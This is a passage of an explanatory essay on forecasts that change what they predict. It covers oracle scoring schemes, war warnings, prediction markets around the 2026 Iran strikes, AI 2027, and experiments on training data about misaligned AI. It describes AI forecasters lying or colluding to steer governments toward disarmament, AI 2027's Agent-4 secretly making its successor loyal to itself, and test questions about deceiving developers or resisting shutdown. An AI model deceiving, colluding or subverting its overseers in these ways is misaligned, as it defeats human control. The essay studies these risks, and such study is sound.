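Several proposals are meant to stop a forecaster from gaining by steering the outcome. They work much better against a forecaster that wants a good score than against one that wants a particular side to win.

#### Scoring only the gap

Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring a forecast by the estimated difference between it and the probabilities that follow its publication. In the earlier example, this would remove the uncertainty term R(1 − R), and so the forecaster's incentive to make events more predictable. The expected penalty would be 0 for the self-consistent forecast of 50% and 0.01 for a forecast of 100%.

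The gap is hard to measure. If two independent outcomes follow the same forecast, the product of their errors equals, on average, the square of the gap, (x − R)². That might work for a forecast published in many similar towns, but an AI–human war would give only one outcome. Even where the method works, all self-consistent forecasts get the same score, so it doesn't help anyone choose between 5% and 90% if both are self-consistent.

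#### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring the forecaster only when nobody reads its answer. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Their design works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
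3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can gain nothing from how people react to its answer, so its best answer is the probability of the event if nobody reads the answer. The published answer is therefore a private forecast, which leaves out the effect of publishing it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but never on the published ones. The self-consistent prediction for that company was 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for giving it.

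This may be an advantage in forecasting war. If the oracle puts the chance of war at 60% assuming nobody reads its forecast, both sides can take that as a warning and negotiate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly says that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. But the forecast doesn't give the chance of war once both sides have read it, so each side has to estimate that for itself.

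Erasures are harder to arrange between enemies than in a laboratory. During an erasure, neither side may ask another forecaster the same question, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people had read the second forecaster's answer. Two hostile governments would have to follow this rule even when the lack of an answer alarmed them. The oracle also needs practice on questions whose outcomes an automated system can record, and there would be no past AI–human wars to practise on. If a war destroyed the scoring system, or if the winner could alter it, the oracle's incentives would change.

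Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. They warn that the worst questions for it are those where giving an answer makes an unlikely possibility likely. Asking whether to expect "war" or "peace" might be such a question, even though the list has only two answers.

#### Forecasters competing with each other

Conditional forecasts avoid some of these problems, but a forecaster can still use them to steer whoever is choosing between actions. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which is easy to adapt to a crisis. Suppose a government can negotiate, with a 50% chance of lasting peace, or arm, with a 25% chance. It scores its forecaster by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the government negotiates and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster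 falsely puts the chance of peace after negotiation at 20%, the government arms and the expected score rises to −0.56. The forecaster gains by steering the government to the worse policy because that policy's failure is easier to predict.

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the world more predictable, because that raises its rivals' scores as much as its own. Suppose both forecasters give negotiation a 20% chance of success, and one switches to the true figure of 50%. If the government believes the more favourable forecast for each policy, it negotiates. The honest forecaster's expected score is −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so after the subtraction the honest one gains 0.22 and the other loses 0.22.

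Hudson proves that under this system the government takes its best action in every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts about that action. Only scoring rules that are zero-sum between the forecasters can guarantee this without favouring particular outcomes in advance, so developers would have to build the incentive in deliberately. In a test with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition learned to steer towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became less accurate overall, and the benefit to the user stopped rising. Models trained under the competitive rule kept improving on both measures.

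The guarantee is weaker for actions the government doesn't take. Forecasters have no direct reason to lie about those, but no strict reason to be honest either. Forecasts of what would happen in a war are in this group as long as everyone avoids war. Hudson shows that occasionally choosing an action at random can make honesty strictly better for more actions, and that the decision maker can exclude catastrophic ones from the random choice. Excluding war is sensible, but it leaves the forecasts about war untested.

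The proof also assumes that the forecasters all know the same true probabilities and care only about their scores. Two AI forecasters that both wanted the humans to disarm could tell the same lie and each accept a score of zero. Replacing one of them with a forecaster loyal to the humans would break up the agreement, but it would not make the other one honest. The remaining partisan could exploit the rule of believing the most favourable forecast for each action by claiming that disarming was 99% certain to bring peace. It would get a bad score for the lie, but it might accept that in order to win control.

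#### Forecasts that each side can check

An audit might catch lies that competition misses. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an audit as a fine that grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability. Suppose the true chance of an event is 80%, and its chance after publication is the average of that figure and the forecast. Under squared error with no fine, the forecaster does best to publish 100%. With an expected fine equal to the squared distance from 80%, it publishes 95%, and with a fine ten times as large, 81.5%. No finite fine fully removes the exaggeration while the forecaster is also paid by score. If it receives a fixed fee instead, it has no reason to exaggerate, because only the fine then depends on its forecast.

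Chan acknowledges that an auditor who can measure the distance from the true probability must already have some idea of that probability. It is also unclear how to fine an algorithm.

Both sides could check a forecaster's skill without examining its motives. Levmore suggests testing prophets by having them make predictions that nobody sees until the outcome is known, so that no reaction can make the predictions true or false. The forecaster would have to deposit identical copies of its predictions with both sides beforehand. Otherwise it could make many predictions and later reveal only the successful ones. The test covers only private forecasts, and it can't show whether the forecaster will be loyal to one side when the stakes are high.

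The forecaster could also publish evidence instead of asking for trust. If it claims that the AI side can run on half its computers, and lets human engineers test this by switching off the other half for an hour, its motives no longer matter. A partisan forecaster can still choose which facts to demonstrate, though. If the humans know that it has measured something, they can treat its silence as a sign that the result was bad for its side, but they can't do this if they don't know about the measurement. And some of the facts that matter most, such as a hidden way into the power grid, lose their value once the other side has checked them.

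## What followed published forecasts of elections, wars and AI

All the response functions so far came from made-up examples. To measure a real one, researchers would have to give different forecasts to similar groups of people and compare what each group did. They can do this with survey volunteers, but they can't repeat the approach to a war with a different forecast. The evidence is therefore best for elections, though voters are in a very different position from two hostile governments.

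### Election forecasts and turnout

The polls Simon had in mind in 1954 predict each candidate's share of the vote. Many American news outlets now also publish each candidate's chance of winning. Before Hillary Clinton lost in 2016, forecasters put her chance at between 70% and 99%, according to the researcher Solomon Messing in Good Authority.

A candidate's predicted vote share and her chance of winning can look very different for the same race. Suppose pollsters expect her to get 52% of the vote, with a margin of error of four points. If their errors follow a bell curve, she has about an 84% chance of getting more than half the vote. With a margin of two points, her chance is 97.5%. A reader who mistakes either probability for a vote share will expect a landslide.

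Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how such numbers affect people. In one experiment, a national sample of Americans read about a hypothetical race. Some saw a candidate's chance of winning, and others saw the equivalent vote share with its margin of error. Those who saw the chance of winning were much more certain who would win. Messing's post about the research, also called *Projecting confidence*, reports p-values below 10⁻¹¹, which all but rules out sampling chance as the explanation.

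In another experiment, which used a game to simulate an election, participants were less likely to vote when the forecast was very high or very low, according to the Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters*. This makes sense if people vote partly to affect the result, since a vote seems to matter less in a race that looks settled.

The game can't show how many real voters would stay at home, because it leaves out most of the habit, duty and party loyalty that also lead people to vote. Clinton said after the election that people had apologised to her for not voting, with explanations such as "I didn't think you needed me." But people who regret not voting may misremember why they didn't. Westwood and his colleagues accept that their work can't settle whether forecasts played a decisive role in 2016, in a reply to critics on R-bloggers titled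 *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*.

The response function depends on whose supporters stay at home, so even an accurate figure for lost turnout would not be enough to work it out. Suppose a candidate would beat her opponent by 52 votes to 48. If a confident forecast keeps 5% of each side's supporters at home, she still gets 52% of the vote. If it keeps only her own supporters at home, it is self-defeating because it shrinks her lead, but one in thirteen of them would have to stay at home to tie the race. If it keeps only her opponent's supporters at home, it is self-fulfilling. Westwood and colleagues found that forecasts were especially prominent in outlets with liberal audiences. This makes a self-defeating effect more plausible for Clinton but does not show that it happened.

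Simon's bandwagon and underdog effects involve voters who change sides, whereas these experiments measured certainty and turnout. The experiments show that people react differently to the same information when a forecast presents it in a different form. Someone publishing a forecast of war would therefore need to know how readers respond to its wording as well as its number.

### Warnings of war

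A warning of attack gives its readers a reason to prevent the attack, which would make the warning look wrong. Suppose an intelligence service warns its government whenever an attack has an 80% chance of happening if the government does nothing. The government mobilises its army after every warning, which deters the attacker and reduces the chance to 10%. About nine in ten warnings will then look like false alarms, although about eight in ten would have come true if the government had ignored them. A useless service that warned only when the chance of attack was 10% regardless of what the government did would have the same record.

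Intelligence scholars associate this warning paradox with Michael Handel, an early leader of their field. In an article on the Yom Kippur War of 1973, he presented five paradoxes of intelligence that summed up his pessimism about preventing surprise attacks. He also argued that the situation and beliefs of Israel's leaders had made surprise inevitable. Israel had put forces on alert that spring, when Egypt seemed to be preparing to attack. No attack came, which could have meant either that the alert had worked or that there had been little danger. When Egypt and Syria attacked in October, Israel had only just begun to call up its reserves.

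The paradox can also weaken later warnings. A government that has seen nine in ten warnings prove false may decide that its intelligence service is useless and stop mobilising. The next warning then has an 80% chance of coming true, and the service's record improves because the government no longer acts on its warnings.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses the 1973 war and Pearl Harbor to argue that waiting for a warning that leaves no room for doubt is a poor basis for military planning. The example above suggests that a better test is whether mobilising reduces the chance of attack enough to justify its cost. In that example, the reduction is 70 percentage points. How often attacks follow warnings is a poor guide to either the reduction or the cost.

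In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) challenges the habit of sorting warnings into successes and failures and offers a more detailed typology. A typology like this is necessary if warnings can prevent what they predict. But it can't show what the enemy would have done if nobody had reacted. Historians can sometimes find this in the enemy's archives, usually long after anyone needs it to judge the forecaster.

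#### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In the months before February 2022, the United States warned publicly that Russia was likely to invade Ukraine. The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* says American agencies identified the likely timing and several plausible plans of attack. The government declassified intelligence unusually quickly, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. The warnings were partly meant to deter Russia, but it invaded anyway.

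A single invasion is weak evidence that publishing the warnings made no difference. Suppose the chance of an invasion was 90% if the warnings had no effect and 60% if they deterred Russia to some extent. An invasion is then only 1.5 times as likely if the warnings had no effect, so someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should still see a 40% chance that the warnings had some deterrent effect. The warnings could also have changed the date of the invasion or how well Ukraine and its allies prepared for it.

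Russian leaders could learn from the warnings that the United States knew their plans and that a surprise attack was no longer possible. In the train game, this would have been enough to change Moriarty's mind, but Russia apparently thought its army could win without surprise. A public forecast of an attack is more likely to be self-defeating if the attack depends on secrecy.

The Cipher Brief also uses the phrase "warning paradox", but for cases where intelligence agencies predict an event correctly and policymakers still don't respond strongly enough, whereas Handel's paradox arises when policymakers do respond.

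### Betting on war

Prediction markets continuously publish forecasts of war. A trader buys a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies roughly a 20% chance. Anyone can see the price, including the governments involved. Polymarket users, who trade anonymously with cryptocurrency, bet more than $1 billion on military decisions and outcomes in 2026, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026).

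The best-documented case is the attack on Iran by the United States and Israel on Saturday, 28 February 2026. By then, traders had traded $529 million in contracts on when American strikes would happen, according to Financial Express' *Polymarket’s ‘war profit’*, which summarises a Financial Times analysis. On the Friday, market prices implied a 7% to 26% chance of a strike by Saturday, according to a New York Times analysis reported in Știrile ProTV's Romanian article *Șase jucători au câștigat 1,2 milioane de dolari*.

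Some traders may have known more than the price suggested, though the low price does not make the market wrong. On the Friday, more than 150 accounts placed bets of at least $1,000 on a strike by the next day, about $855,000 in all. The price stayed low partly because other people bet more money that day against a strike. *Why did Polymarket trading surge an hour before the Iran war started?* (Overton, 2026) examines the last-minute trading and the profits of newly created accounts.

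Some people clearly have traded on secrets. Israel charged two reservists with using classified information to bet on military operations, and Polymarket's referrals to the police contributed to the first two American convictions for insider trading on prediction markets. Estimates of the total amount of insider trading are less certain. A Bloomberg analysis flagged $45 million of unusual trades connected with the Iran war (summarised in Chinese in 杨, 2026, *伊朗战争相关预测市场异常交易累计4500万美元*). The Financial Times looked for accounts that had bet only on Iran and had never lost, and found 13. Their perfect records aren't further evidence of inside knowledge, because the search selected for them. Among thousands of accounts betting on a few events, some will win every time by luck.

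#### Could the price have changed the war?

A prediction market could affect a war by revealing an attack before it happens. If Iranian officials had noticed the last-minute bets and taken them as a warning, they might have had time to move people or equipment. But they would have had to distinguish those bets from others that looked much the same. Earlier in February, someone lost almost $100,000 betting on a strike before the 9th. A government that went on alert after every large bet would soon have false alarms, even if none of its alerts had prevented an attack.

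Betting could also give officials a reason to start a war or to choose its date. Senator Chris Murphy said that people involved in the decision had probably bet on it. The White House said that only the public interest had guided the decision, and no public evidence shows that Murphy is right. One account turned about $60,000 into nearly $500,000. A profit of that size might tempt one official, but it would be an unlikely reason for a whole government to go to war.

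The published analyses examine who made money, and they don't measure whether either government responded to the price. Timing alone can't show whether one did. If officials decide on an attack and some of them then buy contracts, the price rises just before the attack even if the price influences no one.

Market prices in early June also implied only about a 14% chance that the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace agreement by the 15th. The price was still about 12% on the 14th, when Pakistan's prime minister announced a deal, and it passed 80% within six hours. If the talks had failed, it would have been easy to blame the months of low prices. Those prices evidently did not prevent an agreement, though nobody knows whether they made one harder to reach.

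### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027* is probably the most detailed public forecast of a conflict between AI and humans. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research while racing a Chinese rival. One of OpenBrain's systems, Agent-4, secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company.

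The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written another scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, praises the 2021 scenario's accuracy but lists some misses, such as predicting that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, when it did so in late 2022.

A scenario is harder to judge than a probability. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, explains that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He adds that every extra detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The group did not intend the scenario as a claim that these exact events would happen. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so he thought events were about as likely to unfold more slowly as more quickly.

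The group has graded itself twice. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so that a year of the story would take about 18 months. Some of the results were:

- The best score on a programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
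- The top American companies were within about two months of each other, whereas the scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead.

The overall grade depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the graders preferred to average over categories. The length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete reliably grew at 104% of the pace in the group's 2025 model but only 66% of the pace in a graph the group had published, because the graph contained an error. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a blog that questioned the grading, one of the graders explained that the low score for AI's contribution to software research came mostly from lowering their estimate of where it had started.

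In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. Most qualitative predictions for 2025 had been accurate, but those for mid-2026 were less so. As far as the authors knew, China had not merged its AI projects under state control, and they doubted that the leading American companies were as secure as OpenBrain was in the scenario.

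#### A forecast with a condition attached

The August update also changed what the group claims to forecast. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the simplest method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the part of this multiplier above 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires programmers to be 20 times as fast. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

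The forecasters now say that such dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and they admit that they hadn't made this clear before. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for a deliberate slowdown, but some of the forecasters had assumed there wouldn't be one. They decided that a forecast without slowdowns was more informative than one that included a guess at how likely governments were to intervene.

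If legislators respond to this conditional forecast by limiting computing power, they don't make it wrong, but nobody will be able to check the original date. Even with the condition, publishing a forecast of rapid progress might persuade investors to pay for more data centres, which would make the milestone feasible sooner.

#### Calls to slow down

The AI Futures Project has tried to make sure that its fastest forecasts don't come true. In 2026, it followed its timelines with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called the least bad plan it knew of, and *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation. A member testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. On 10 November, the group published an update, predicting in the title an intelligence explosion "in 2027 After All", along with a proposal for companies to disclose how they use their computing power, as a first step towards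 slowing down.

If a slowdown follows the forecasts, they might be the cause, but the same rapid progress that leads forecasters to shorten their timelines can also alarm legislators directly. A legislator who had never heard of *AI 2027* might support limits after seeing what the latest systems could do. To show that the forecast mattered, a historian would need evidence such as records of a meeting in which officials changed their minds because of it. The order of events isn't enough, especially when the same people wrote both the forecasts and the proposals.

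The slower pace does not show that the forecast defeated itself either. The benchmark score fell short in mid-2025, only a few months after publication, which was too little time for a warning to slow a whole industry. The early estimates may simply have been too fast. They have since moved both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

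Harel suggested looking for a theory that predicts well until people start to believe it. Kokotajlo's two scenarios are far too few for this test, though they could seem to fit the pattern, since the 2021 one did well before he was widely known and the later, famous one predicted faster progress than occurred. They also covered different years and made different kinds of predictions, so the second could have done worse even if nobody had read it.

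### Forecasts as training data

A forecast can also influence AI systems by becoming part of their training data. Companies train language models on text from the internet, including stories and predictions about AI systems that deceive or attack people. A model that learns to write as an AI assistant may learn from this text how AI assistants behave. If so, forecasts of hostile AI could help produce hostile AI, even if no human reader acts on them.

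*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four language models almost from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was far smaller than leading commercial models. One model received ordinary web text. Another received web text from which a blocklist had removed most text about AI, about 9% of documents. The other two received ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. In one model's documents the AI chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown, and in the other's it chose the aligned one.

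The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents did not cover.

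| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misbehavior only from 45% to 51% in the situations they covered and left it at 40% in others. Picking answers at random would give 50%, so 51% is hard to interpret as a strong preference for misbehaving. The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which extended to situations they did not cover. Perhaps the models trained on these documents learned a general rule, such as choosing whichever action sounds more responsible, that works on almost any question of this kind.

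Removing text about AI also reduced misaligned choices, from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI does some harm. But the blocklist removed nearly everything about AI, including news reports and technical papers, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of forecasts. One percent of the training text came to about 5 billion tokens, or word fragments, roughly as many as in 40,000 long books. A single scenario is negligible by comparison, unless thousands of people copy and discuss it.

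#### Does later training remove the effect?

The AI Futures Project had already responded to the concern that *AI 2027* might help cause the misalignment it described. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, published in July 2025, accepts that models can pick up bad behaviour from text about it, but considers the effect weak in practice. Companies first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then teach it how to behave (post-training). In an experiment the post discusses, models that read documents about cheating on tasks became more likely to cheat, but every kind of post-training that dealt with the models' behaviour sharply reduced the cheating. The AI Futures Project concluded that a prophecy usually fulfils itself in this way only if it is extremely prominent in the training text and developers do little to correct its effect afterwards.

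Tice and colleagues' results partly support this. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier to train away. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after post-training. The benefits of training on documents about aligned AI also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

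The experiment has other limits, most of them noted in the paper. Choosing between two written actions is much easier than carrying out a deception, which small models can't do well enough to test. Each pretraining run used about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers did not repeat the runs to see how much the results varied by chance. Their post-training was simpler than what leading companies do, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, not AI systems seeking power. The results could therefore be stronger or weaker in a large commercial model.

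None of this gives forecasters much reason to withhold their forecasts. In these experiments, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and developers can add good examples without asking anyone to stop publishing. The documents that helped often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so even a frightening scenario could be useful if it included such a choice. Developers worried about a particular forecast could leave it out of the training text, but a finished system could still find it online and take it into account when deciding what to do.
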